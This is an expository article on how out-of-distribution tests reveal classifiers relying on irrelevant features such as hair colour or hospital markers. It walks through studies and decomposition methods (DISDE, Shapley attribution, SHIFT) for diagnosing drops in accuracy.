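# Using out-of-distribution test results to find the irrelevant features a model depends on and to guide debugging

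## What it means for a model to depend on an irrelevant feature

A machine-learning classifier learns from labeled examples to label new ones. Developers usually test it on examples held back from the same collection, which is a sound check as long as later data resemble that collection. When the data change, accuracy can fall sharply. A common reason is that the model relies on a feature that is irrelevant to the task, such as the background of a photograph or a hospital's mark on an X-ray.

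Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six image networks to predict gender from photographs in CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces. They chose the training pictures so that hair colour correlated with gender. On held-out pictures with the same pairing, the networks were right 99.13 per cent of the time on average. On pictures with the pairing reversed, they were right 28.34 per cent of the time. If the new pictures were merely harder, accuracy would fall towards about 50 per cent, the score expected from guessing. To score far below that, a network must be using a rule that is now usually wrong. Since the experimenters had reversed the pairing between hair colour and gender, the networks were probably relying on hair colour.

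A *shifted test*, also called an out-of-distribution test, uses data whose distribution differs from that of the training data. A *relevant feature* is a property of the input that determines the correct answer for the task as intended. An *irrelevant feature* can change without changing the correct answer, even if the two are closely correlated in some set of photographs. An irrelevant feature is a *shortcut* only if a trained model uses it.

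*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) offers an exact way to define whether a model depends on a feature Z. It uses X(z) to denote the input as it would have been had Z taken the value z, with everything else unchanged. A model f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) for every pair of values z and z'. A model that depends on hair colour violates this equation for some faces, because changing only the hair colour changes its output. Finding a correlation in the data therefore does not establish that the model depends on the correlated feature.

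Whether a feature is irrelevant depends on the task. In CelebA, hair colour is irrelevant if the task is to predict gender, but *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses hair colour as the answer and treats gender as the irrelevant feature. Researchers also disagree about what makes a correlation objectionable. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed 287 papers, many of which gave more than one reason: 44 per cent cited failure to generalise, 36 per cent irrelevance, 28 per cent harm and 18 per cent a difference from how people do the task. Only 4 per cent used a causal definition. Bell and Wang conclude that the judgement usually reflects what the developer wants. You cannot tell from the training data alone which features are irrelevant.

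*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates. Water birds do spend more time near water, but a photographer's signature that appears only on the water-bird pictures is an accident of the dataset. Knowing the source of a correlation helps because a fairer sample would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with water.

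### Why plain training learns shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many scattered failures under the name *shortcut learning*. In its toy experiment, a small network learned to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could separate the classes by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing it on new pictures with the same layout cannot show which of these it uses. When Geirhos and colleagues broke the link between position and class, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had learned position.

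Nothing in the training objective discouraged it. *Plain training*, also called empirical risk minimisation, looks for the parameters that minimise the average error on the N training examples:

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ measures how wrong the prediction f(x_i) is when the answer is y_i. Any feature that lowers this sum will do.

A shortcut sometimes helps a model during training because it carries real information. If the relevant features leave some doubt about the answer, the best possible predictor for the training distribution also uses the irrelevant feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines a spurious feature as one that, during training but not in deployment, adds information about the target beyond what the core feature provides. This definition covers only such cases, so it is too narrow for many perception tasks, where the relevant feature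 already determines the label. In those tasks a shortcut adds no information, but models trained in the standard way often learn it anyway.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trained a linear model that depended on an irrelevant feature. Each input had 300 coordinates. One was the label, another was ten times larger in scale and agreed with the label in 90 per cent of training cases, and the remaining 298 were random noise. A model that used only the label coordinate would make no errors. The trained model classified all 1,000 training examples correctly, but its accuracy fell below 40 per cent on data where the large coordinate agreed with the label only 10 per cent of the time.

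Puli and colleagues trace this to gradient descent favouring the smallest weights that keep every training example a fixed distance on the correct side of the boundary. A shortcut feature with large values needs only a small weight to reach that distance. The model can fit the few training examples that contradict the shortcut by using their noise, which doesn't help it classify new exceptions. Lim and colleagues reply that this cannot be the whole explanation, because in their analysis of linear networks, a feature shared by most of the training data is learned faster and keeps more influence on the finished model even when the training method limits those distances.

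How much a network depends on a feature is also affected by how easily it can extract that feature. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) calls this availability and separates it from how well the feature predicts the label. In one set of experiments, the core feature matched the label 90 per cent of the time and the shortcut 85 per cent, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times stronger. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the shortcut more than the statistically optimal classifier would, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models were relatively unbiased here, which seems to contradict Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because these inputs had no noise coordinates that a model could use to memorise exceptions.

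*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) reports an extreme case in which networks used only one simple feature, even though any one of 249 complex features was also sufficient on its own to predict the label.

Collecting more of the same data can stop a model depending on one irrelevant feature but make it depend on another. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description's total length is L + N·D, where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model, D is the number of extra bits per label needed because its predictions are imperfect, and N is the number of examples. With little data, L dominates, which favours a crude rule such as "water means water bird". As N grows, a more complicated rule based on the bird gives a shorter total. But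 if an even more complicated rule that works out where each picture came from predicts the training labels better still, enough data will favour that rule, and it may fail in a new place. The paper's experiments on coloured digits with watermarks followed the predicted sequence.

### Marginal, conditional and joint shift

Hu and colleagues wanted a way to build shifted tests systematically. They split the input into relevant features X* and irrelevant features X~, with Y for the label, and made three assumptions:

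- The joint distribution of relevant features and labels, P(X*, Y), is the same in training and test data.
- Within a class, relevant and irrelevant features are independent: P(X*, X~ | Y) = P(X* | Y) P(X~ | Y).
- The class proportions P(Y) do not change.

The fixed class proportions already follow from the fixed P(X*, Y), since summing over X* gives P(Y). The work is done by independence within a class. Multiply both sides of that equation by P(Y), and the result is

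P(X*, X~, Y) = P(X*, Y) P(X~, Y) / P(Y)

On the right-hand side, P(X*, Y) and P(Y) are fixed, so only P(X~, Y) can change. It factors as P(X~) P(Y | X~). A *marginal shift* changes P(X~), how often each hair colour occurs, but not P(Y | X~), how gender relates to hair colour. A *conditional shift* changes P(Y | X~), and a *joint shift* changes both.

The two parts cannot always be changed independently. Suppose there are only two hair colours, 90 per cent of the blond people are women, 90 per cent of the black-haired people are men, and the classes are equal in size. Making blond hair more common without changing these percentages would raise the share of women, so the classes would no longer be equal in size. Marginal shifts are cleanest when hair colour is unrelated to gender to begin with.

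*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines types of shift differently. *Diversity shift* involves feature values that occur in only one of the two datasets, and *correlation shift* involves shared values whose relation to the label differs between them. If the frequency of familiar hair colours changes but their relation to gender stays the same, Hu and colleagues call this a marginal shift, while Ye and colleagues count it as neither of their two types.

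Assuming that P(X*, Y) is fixed rules out new kinds of face, a changed mix of classes, and any change in what the label means. Assuming independence within a class rules out irrelevant features that vary with relevant ones. Hair colour probably violates this second assumption, because grey-haired people tend to be older and age alters the face.

Veitch and colleagues describe text that can't be cleanly split into relevant and irrelevant parts. Suppose a model predicts how helpful readers will find a product review, and its developer wants it to ignore the reviewer's sentiment. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review, which really is more helpful, so part of the text is both an effect of sentiment and a cause of the label.

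Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use closely related restrictions to create tasks on which plain training ought to succeed, and note that each restriction rules out a different way of failing. Models trained this way still relied on the irrelevant feature. The formula is best read as a way to design controlled tests, and is a poor guide to everything that can change when a model is deployed.

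### The hair-colour experiment

For CelebA, Hu and colleagues selected 9,600 images, 1,200 for each combination of two genders and four hair colours (black, blond, brown and grey). They used these images to build a training set and a shifted test for each type of shift. The table gives average accuracy over the six networks, in per cent.

| Shift | Ordinary test | Shifted test | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
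| Marginal | 97.85 | 87.81 | 10.04 |
| Conditional | 99.13 | 28.34 | 70.79 |
| Joint | 96.96 | 67.65 | 29.31 |

The joint shifts here were less extreme by construction, so these results don't show that joint shifts are milder than conditional ones. The ordinary test also failed as a way of choosing between networks. In the conditional setting, VGG11 had the lowest ordinary accuracy of the six networks, 98.70 per cent, but the second-highest shifted accuracy, 33.70 per cent. The conditional shift lowered accuracy even more on coloured handwritten digits, where five networks averaged 97.64 per cent on the ordinary test and 0.28 per cent on the shifted one. A rule based on colour alone would score about the same as the latter if the relationship between colour and label were completely reversed.

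When a task has two classes and the shortcut points to the wrong one, every wrong answer matches the shortcut, so only a score well below chance suggests that the model depends on it. In tasks with more options, errors that match the shortcut can be counted separately from other errors. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and verbal instructions, pairs each instruction with a visual cue that belonged to a different task in training. It reports a shortcut rate, the percentage of these trials in which the robot attempts the task that matches the cue. Other failures, such as dropping an object, do not raise this rate.

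In the marginal test, Hu and colleagues trained on blond and black hair and tested on brown and grey. Accuracy fell by ten points, which is odd because hair colour did not predict gender in the training data. They found the same effect with digits of a single colour. A ResNet18 network trained on 1,000 red digits scored 98.90 per cent on red digits and 9.10 per cent on blue ones. When trained on the full set of red digits, it scored 85.75 per cent on blue. They infer that more data reduces the dependence, but their figures are mixed. A small two-layer network trained on green digits scored 80.20 per cent on red ones after training on 1,000 images and 14.19 per cent after training on the full set.

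Hu and colleagues say these networks use colour to discriminate between classes. A simpler interpretation is that the networks had not been trained on blue digits. They still depend on colour by Veitch and colleagues' definition, because recolouring a digit changes the prediction, but they need not have learned a false association between colour and label.

The experiment is now dated, since it used small image classifiers and artificial shifts, but a proposal near the end of the paper has lasted. Hu and colleagues borrowed the term "bug" from software engineering for an irrelevant feature that significantly harms performance. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) had already listed spurious correlations among a model's bugs, in order to test whether explanation methods could expose them. Hu and colleagues instead proposed finding bugs by running shifted tests on one candidate feature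 after another.

When accuracy falls, debugging follows roughly this order. Developers first rule out causes other than an irrelevant feature, then look for features that might be responsible and change them directly to see whether the model's answers change too. They decide whether the feature is irrelevant to the intended task before repairing the model. They then test again, because the repair may have shifted the dependence to another feature.

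## Separating dependence on a feature from other causes of a drop in accuracy

A model's accuracy can drop on a shifted test even if the model doesn't depend on any irrelevant feature. A small test set gives an imprecise score, so the drop may be due to chance. The labels may be wrong or follow a different definition, or a bug in the data-preparation software may have corrupted some inputs. The new data may also contain a different mix of classes, more hard cases, or kinds of input that never occurred in training. Each cause produces different evidence, and most take little work to check.

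| Cause | What it looks like | Cheap check |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The gap changes size or sign on a fresh sample | Compute a confidence interval for the gap |
| Wrong or differently defined labels | On many "errors", a careful reader agrees with the model | Relabel a random sample from both datasets under one rule |
| Data-processing fault | Missing values, zeros or changed units appear suddenly | Compare each variable's range and missing rate, then trace its source |
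| Changed class mix | Accuracy within each class holds steady while the average falls | Compare accuracy class by class |
| More hard cases | People also disagree more often | Have the same people label both datasets |
| New kinds of input | Errors gather on inputs unlike any training example | Train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart and look at the inputs it separates easily |
| Shortcut | Errors gather where a feature appears with an unusual label | Compare accuracy where the feature agrees with its usual label and where it conflicts |

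The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n examples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.5 points at 85 per cent accuracy on 200 examples. The difference between two such accuracies has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so sampling noise alone could easily produce a five-point drop.

A change in the mix of classes can also lower overall accuracy. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of healthy patients and 70 per cent of ill ones. If the share of ill patients rises from 10 to 40 per cent, its overall accuracy falls from 92.5 to 85 per cent, even though its accuracy on each class is unchanged.

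Hard cases can end up in a test set even when its builders try to keep them out. Models scored 11.7 points lower on ImageNet-v2, a second test set for ImageNet, which is a large collection of labelled photographs. The builders of ImageNet-v2 had matched the two sets on how often annotators accepted a picture's label, but they had only about ten annotators per picture. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) point out in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that ambiguous pictures were probably more common among the new candidates, so a new picture's high acceptance rate was more likely to be due to chance. They repeated the measurement with 40 annotators per picture and found average acceptance rates of 85.2 per cent for the old set and 80.7 per cent for the new one. After they corrected for the bias, only 3.6 points of the drop, give or take 1.5, remained unexplained.

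A data-processing fault can look exactly like a real change in the population. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music-streaming service. Recorded activity falls if people listen less. It also falls if a failed database join fills the activity columns with zeros, but in that case nobody has become more likely to leave. Leest and colleagues tried two ways of estimating the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, without new labels. When they reweighted old labelled examples to resemble the new inputs, the estimate was off by 0.01 if listening had fallen and by 0.16 if the join had failed. When they matched new inputs to old ones and kept the old labels, it was off by 0.41 if listening had fallen and by 0.05 if the join had failed. Each method works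 only if its assumption about the cause is right, so engineers have to inspect the pipeline to find the cause.

### A pneumonia model that recognised hospitals

Several of these causes can occur together. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and an Indiana hospital network. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 per cent of the NIH images and 1.0 per cent of the Indiana images. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

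A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. The high joint score came largely from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861 on the joint test. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9 per cent of NIH and Mount Sinai images, partly from the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner to mark left and right.

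The jointly trained network's score fell from 0.931 on the ordinary test to 0.815 in Indiana, but 0.815 was still the highest Indiana score of the three networks that Zech and colleagues compared. The networks trained on one hospital system scored 0.725 and 0.756 there. Much of the fall came from an inflated starting score, because the shortcut improved the network's result on the ordinary test.

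To test the explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5 per cent and varied only the share of pneumonia cases that came from each system.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
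| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The gap nearly vanished when the hospitals had equal rates, which is good evidence that the hospital's identity was responsible. The evidence that unequal rates made the networks worse in Indiana is weaker, because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95 per cent intervals for the lowest and highest scores there overlap (0.552 to 0.730 and 0.645 to 0.819).

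The Mount Sinai labels also followed a looser rule than those from the other two sites, counting an X-ray as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Zech and colleagues think this rule, along with sicker patients, could account for much of the difference in pneumonia rates. So part of the accuracy the network gained by recognising Mount Sinai X-rays may have come from the looser labelling.

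Removing the obvious marks may not stop a network from using differences between data sources. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a later study of COVID-19 X-rays, found that networks could still use these differences in images cropped to the lungs.

### Splitting the fall into three terms

Zech and colleagues were able to rebuild their training sets to test one explanation. But often a developer has only a trained model and two labelled datasets, and wants to know how much of the drop in accuracy comes from each kind of change between them. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) offers a method for this called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition).

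Let P be the training distribution and Q the new one, with densities p and q over inputs x. Let ℓ be the loss on one example, say 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. R_P(x) is the model's average loss on input x under P, and R_Q(x) is its average loss on the same input under Q. If these differ at the same x, the relation between input and label must have changed. But the comparison makes sense only for inputs that occur in both datasets. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution S with density

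s(x) ∝ p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

This is large where both datasets have many examples and zero where either has none. The total rise in loss is E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P]. Adding and subtracting E_S[R_P] and E_S[R_Q] splits it into three terms:

- The *hard-case term*, E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P], is large if the inputs common to both datasets were already harder for the model than the average training input.
- The *conditional term*, E_S[R_Q − R_P], is large if the model does worse on the same inputs because their labels have changed.
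- The *new-input term*, E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q], is large if the model does badly on inputs that are common in the new data but rare or absent in training.

Suppose a model reads three kinds of X-ray. The figures below are invented, and all are percentages.

| Kind of X-ray | Share of P | Share of Q | Share of S | Error under P | Error under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient standing | 75 | 25 | 60 | 5 | 10 |
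| Patient in bed | 25 | 25 | 40 | 20 | 25 |
| New scanner | 0 | 50 | 0 | none seen | 40 |

For standing patients, pq/(p + q) is 0.75 × 0.25 / 1 = 0.1875. For patients in bed it is 0.25 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.125. Scaling these to add up to one gives the shares of 60 and 40 per cent. The four averages are then:

- E_P[R_P] = 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 20 = 8.75
- E_S[R_P] = 0.60 × 5 + 0.40 × 20 = 11
- E_S[R_Q] = 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 25 = 16
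- E_Q[R_Q] = 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.50 × 40 = 28.75

Of the 20-point rise in error, the hard-case term accounts for 2.25 points, the conditional term for 5 and the new-input term for 12.75, so collecting labelled images from the new scanner should help most.

Real inputs rarely fall into three distinct kinds, and nobody knows p(x) and q(x). Cai and colleagues therefore train a second classifier to predict which dataset an input came from. When the two samples are equal in size, they weight each training example by π(x), the classifier's probability that x came from Q, and each new example by 1 − π(x). Both weighted samples then approximate S. An input gets almost no weight if the classifier confidently assigns it to the dataset it came from.

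Tests of DISDE on census data used shifts with known causes. In one test, a model was trained to predict employment in West Virginia and applied in Maryland. Its inputs left out education, which differs between the states and affects employment. Accuracy was 70 per cent in West Virginia and 61 per cent in Maryland. The conditional term accounted for 6.29 points of the drop, with a standard error of about one point, and the other two terms for 0.78 and 1.35. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70 per cent. In another test, a model was trained only on people aged 25 or under and tested on everyone. The new-input term was 17.21 points, and the others were close to zero.

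The choice of remedy is less clear in a milder version, where young people were merely over-represented in training. The hard-case term was larger than in the previous version, at 2.03 points, and Cai and colleagues took this as a sign that reweighting the existing data might suffice. Reweighting did raise accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 per cent. But the new-input term was larger still, at 5.15 points, and they concede that the division between the two terms can be somewhat arbitrary.

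### Where a shortcut appears

A shortcut can appear in any of DISDE's three terms, depending on the variable used to compare the datasets, so no term measures shortcuts specifically. DISDE allows any variable Z in place of the whole input x, including a single feature, the label, or the internal features of a network.

Suppose a dataset of coloured digits has two classes and two colours, each equally common. The colour agrees with the class 90 per cent of the time in the training data and 10 per cent of the time in the new data. A model that uses only colour has an error rate of 10 per cent in training and 90 per cent on the new data, a rise of 80 percentage points.

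Suppose first that Z is the whole image. The digit's shape still determines its label, so the conditional term is zero. The shift changes how common the images are, with those whose colour conflicts with their class rising from 10 to 90 per cent. S gives equal weight to agreeing and conflicting images, so the model's error on S is 50 per cent. The hard-case term is 50 − 10 = 40 percentage points, and the new-input term is 90 − 50 = 40 percentage points.

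If Z is colour alone, the conditional term instead accounts for the full 80-point drop, because the error for each colour has risen from 10 to 90 per cent. The other two terms are zero because each colour is as common as before, which makes S the same as P and Q. This is the conditional shift of Hu and colleagues.

| | Hard-case term | Conditional term | New-input term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z is the whole image | 40 | 0 | 40 |
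| Z is the colour | 0 | 80 | 0 |

A developer who runs only the whole-image version could easily conclude that the new images are just harder or less familiar. Running both versions helps distinguish a shortcut from bad labels. If someone had swapped the two labels throughout the new data without changing the images, the conditional term would be 80 points in both rows. The pattern in the table doesn't prove that the model uses a shortcut, since colour might have shifted together with another feature that the model really uses. Changing the colour of individual images, which a later section covers, tests this directly.

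According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), changes in the inputs are common in computer vision because people label images consistently, while changes in the relation between input and label are common in tables because important variables are missing. So a large conditional term in a table is often due to a missing column, as it was with education in Maryland.

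Setting Z to a network's internal features can show why a repair failed. Cai and colleagues compared two networks that classify land use in satellite images, one trained normally and the other with DANN, a method that makes the internal features of old and new images hard to tell apart. The hard-case, conditional and new-input terms were 2.82, −0.04 and 4.62 points for the plain network, and 0.25, 5.29 and 1.49 points for DANN. DANN had made the features look alike, as intended, but the same features now went with different labels, and the total fall in accuracy was almost the same as for the plain network.

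DISDE compares a model's performance on inputs that both datasets share, so it doesn't work if they share none. This is a practical problem for images. If a classifier can identify which hospital an image came from as reliably as the one Zech and colleagues trained, the hospitals' datasets have almost no shared inputs to compare. DISDE also requires a loss averaged over examples, so it cannot directly decompose worst-group accuracy.

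### Dividing the fall among causes

DISDE compares the datasets on one set of variables at a time. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the drop in accuracy among many possible changes at once, but its method needs a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly influence which. The graph splits the data distribution into mechanisms, each of which is the distribution of one variable given its direct causes. For coloured digits, the label influences the colour, and both influence the image, so the mechanisms are P(label), P(colour | label) and P(image | colour, label).

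For any set C of mechanisms, let Val(C) be the change in average loss if only the mechanisms in C switch to their new form. The order of switching matters, because two changes together can do more harm than the sum of each alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among players. It averages a mechanism's effect over every order in which the n mechanisms could switch:

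Attr(d) = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ Val(C ∪ {d}) − Val(C) ]

where the sum runs over all sets C that leave out d. Suppose a change in age raises error by 2 points on its own, a change in scanner by 10, and both together by 16. Age adds 2 if it switches first and 6 if it switches second, so its share is 4. The scanner's share is the average of 10 and 14, which is 12. The shares always add up to the total, here 16 points, and a mechanism that did not change gets zero.

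The combinations never occur in real data, so Zhang and colleagues estimate each Val(C) by using classifiers to reweight training examples, much as in DISDE. They assume that the graph is correct and includes every relevant variable, that mechanisms can change independently, and that the new data contain no values that were impossible in training.

The causal graph has to come from knowledge of how the data arose, because the data alone don't determine it. In one of the paper's examples, Y causes X and the average of Y changes. In another, X causes Y and the average of X changes. A linear model's error in predicting Y from X rises by the same amount in both, but the right explanation is the change in Y in the first example and the change in X in the second.

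With the right graph, the method can identify a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues tested it on coloured digits by changing how often colour agreed with the label. For a network with plain training, the method attributed the whole drop in accuracy to the change in P(colour | label). For a network trained with GroupDRO, which tries to protect the group with the highest loss, it attributed almost none of the drop to that change, because the network made little use of colour. When they used a wrong graph that treated each variable separately, the results were meaningless, because the overall frequency of each colour had not changed.

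They also generated artificial faces, varied how common certain attributes were, and tested a gender classifier on them. Changing how often women and men wore lipstick and how often smiling people had their mouths open lowered accuracy by up to 6 points, and they attributed almost all of the drop to the change in lipstick. This is consistent with the strong link between lipstick and gender in the training faces.

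The hospital results are less certain. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care using data from hospitals in the US Midwest, with some older patients removed, and tested it on hospitals in the South. Their method attributed 29.5 per cent of the rise in error to age, and adding older Midwestern patients to the training data reduced the gap by 36.6 per cent. But they had only 250 patients from the South. In their simulation, where the true attributions were known, the typical error of one attribution was about 0.18 with 1,000 examples, roughly as large as the true value of 0.17. With 50,000 examples, it was about 0.04.

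Shapley values can also separate the effect of changed labels from the effect of changed images, if the causal graph includes both. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans, using data from 53 patients, four imaging centres and seven annotators. When they tested against a different annotator's outlines, annotation accounted for an average of 7.4 points of the fall in overlap and image acquisition for 1.6. When they tested on a different centre, acquisition accounted for an average of 6.5 points and annotation for 2.6. The expected factor had the larger average effect in both tests, but the standard deviations were as large as the effects.

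Before labels arrive, a developer can still study why the model's predictions changed. *ShapShift* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) attributes a change in the average prediction to changes in the make-up of named subgroups, such as the share of employed loan applicants who earn under $50,000. This explains why a bank's model approves more loans, but it doesn't show whether the extra approvals are mistakes.

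### Finding who is affected and which variables explain it

Few developers have a causal graph they trust, but *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) shows how to divide an average drop in accuracy among variables without one. Because an average can hide a large drop in a small subgroup, *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to subgroups with a framework called SHIFT. SHIFT uses a series of yes-or-no tests instead of estimating each cause's share of the drop, so it needs less data.

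The user first chooses the smallest group worth worrying about and the smallest rise in loss, τ, that matters. For any group A, in the notation used above, the rise in loss splits into two parts:

E_Q[R_Q − R_P | A] + ( E_Q[R_P | A] − E_P[R_P | A] )

The left part is an outcome shift, a change in the labels of the same inputs, and the right part is a covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur within the group. For each part, SHIFT tests the hypothesis that no sufficiently large group has a rise of more than τ. It uses one portion of the data to find the group that seems worst affected and tests that group on the rest, to avoid counting a group that stood out by chance as a discovery.

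If either test finds such a group, a second stage tests possible explanations. For a covariate shift, it changes only the distribution of one variable or a small set to the new one, and keeps the other variables' relation to that set as it was in training. For an outcome shift, it lets the label's new probability depend only on the chosen variables and the old probability. It then tests whether this partial change leaves a rise of more than τ unexplained in any group. If the test finds no such group, the chosen variables are a possible explanation for the rise.

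This logic is unusual because a variable is listed when a test fails to reject it. Tests reject less often when there is little data, so the list may include variables that explain very little. Singh and colleagues leave an expert to check the listed variables.

In simulations with 8,000 examples from each distribution, SHIFT detected a harmful outcome shift in a subgroup 56 per cent of the time, while two standard tests for changed distributions detected it 26 and 6 per cent of the time. SHIFT detected a covariate shift 94 per cent of the time, compared with 0 and 46 per cent for the same two tests. In another simulation, two variables shifted but only one affected performance. SHIFT flagged only that one, while the standard tests flagged both.

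Singh and colleagues then applied a Nebraska model that predicts public health insurance coverage to data from Louisiana, where its accuracy was 13.7 points lower. SHIFT found a group, about half the Louisiana sample, in which accuracy fell by 19.4 points, and pointed to demographic variables. Updating the model only for that group and those variables gave an AUC of 0.748, compared with 0.730 for full retraining. The confidence intervals overlap, so the narrow update was at least competitive but not clearly better. Full retraining lowered one subgroup's AUC to 0.418, compared with 0.664 after the narrow update, though both estimates are very uncertain.

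In their other case, Singh and colleagues found a data-processing fault rather than a shortcut. A model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions lost 6.1 points of accuracy when they moved it from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which serves many poorer patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency visits for both the outcome shift and the covariate shift. This suggested that the variable's meaning had changed, and the two hospitals had indeed extracted it differently. After they corrected this, the covariate test no longer found a significant fall in accuracy in any subgroup. Retraining the model to ignore emergency visits would have discarded a useful variable.

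All of these methods can attribute a drop in accuracy only to recorded variables. Tables have named columns, but a developer must first turn images and text into features. General-purpose features allow only a coarse answer. Zhang and colleagues used a pretrained network to represent tissue images from five hospitals, and attributed most of the fall in tumour detection to a change in the images. As the coloured digits show, this result is equally compatible with a shortcut and with unfamiliar tissue. Singh and colleagues ran SHIFT on online comments, each represented by 768 numbers, and detected falls in accuracy, but SHIFT can explain such falls in terms of variables only if someone has specified the concepts in advance.

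Investigators may not think to test for the right concept. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell Mount Sinai's emergency-department X-rays from its inpatient ones with 100 per cent accuracy, and that pneumonia rates differed between the two. They noticed that the emergency department's files had inverted colours, with air showing as white, only when they looked through the images.

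## Testing a list of suspected features one at a time

A developer who already suspects certain features can test them directly, without a causal graph. Hu and colleagues propose a workflow with three steps:

1. List the irrelevant features that the model might be using. For a gender classifier, these could include expression, hair colour and clothing.
2. For each feature, build shifted tests that change only that feature's distribution. Use both marginal and conditional shifts, each in several sizes.
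3. Compare accuracy across the tests. A feature is a bug if shifting it does significant harm, and the type of shift that does the harm suggests what the model has learned.

If accuracy falls only under conditional shifts, the model has probably learned a link between the feature and the label. If it falls under marginal shifts too, the training data may have had too few examples of some of the feature's values.

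The main drawback is the labelling. To shift hair colour, a tester has to know the hair colour in every test photograph. CelebA comes with 40 labelled attributes for each face, but most datasets have nothing similar, so Hu and colleagues suggest training a small classifier to recognise each candidate feature.

### Comparing agreeing and conflicting cases

Here is an invented example. A gender classifier was trained on photographs in which hair colour usually went with gender. On new photographs, it is right 96 per cent of the time when hair colour and gender agree as they did in training, and 61 per cent of the time when they conflict. If a is the share of photographs that agree, overall accuracy is

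96a + 61(1 − a)

| Share of photographs that agree | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|
| 95% | 94.25% |
| 50% | 78.5% |
| 5% | 62.75% |

The classifier is the same in every row, and so is the 35-point gap between the two groups, but overall accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of each group in the test set. Overall accuracy can also rank the wrong model higher. A second classifier that is 94 per cent accurate in both groups would score slightly lower on a test where 95 per cent of cases agree, even though it is 33 points better on the conflicting ones. It is best to report both groups' accuracies along with the gap, since a model that is equally bad on both groups has no gap.

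A gap also needs a confidence interval, and its width depends mostly on the smaller group. These are the 95 per cent intervals for the invented classifier on three tests of 2,000 photographs:

| Agreeing / conflicting photographs | Accuracy when they agree | Accuracy when they conflict | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,980 / 20 | 95.1–96.9% | 39.6–82.4% | 13.6–56.4 |
| 1,900 / 100 | 95.1–96.9% | 51.4–70.6% | 25.4–44.6 |
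| 1,000 / 1,000 | 94.8–97.2% | 58.0–64.0% | 31.7–38.3 |

With only 20 conflicting photographs, the tester can tell there is a gap but not whether it is small or enormous. The tester would probably miss a real gap of 10 points. Adding more agreeing photographs would barely help, so extra labelling effort should go into finding conflicting ones.

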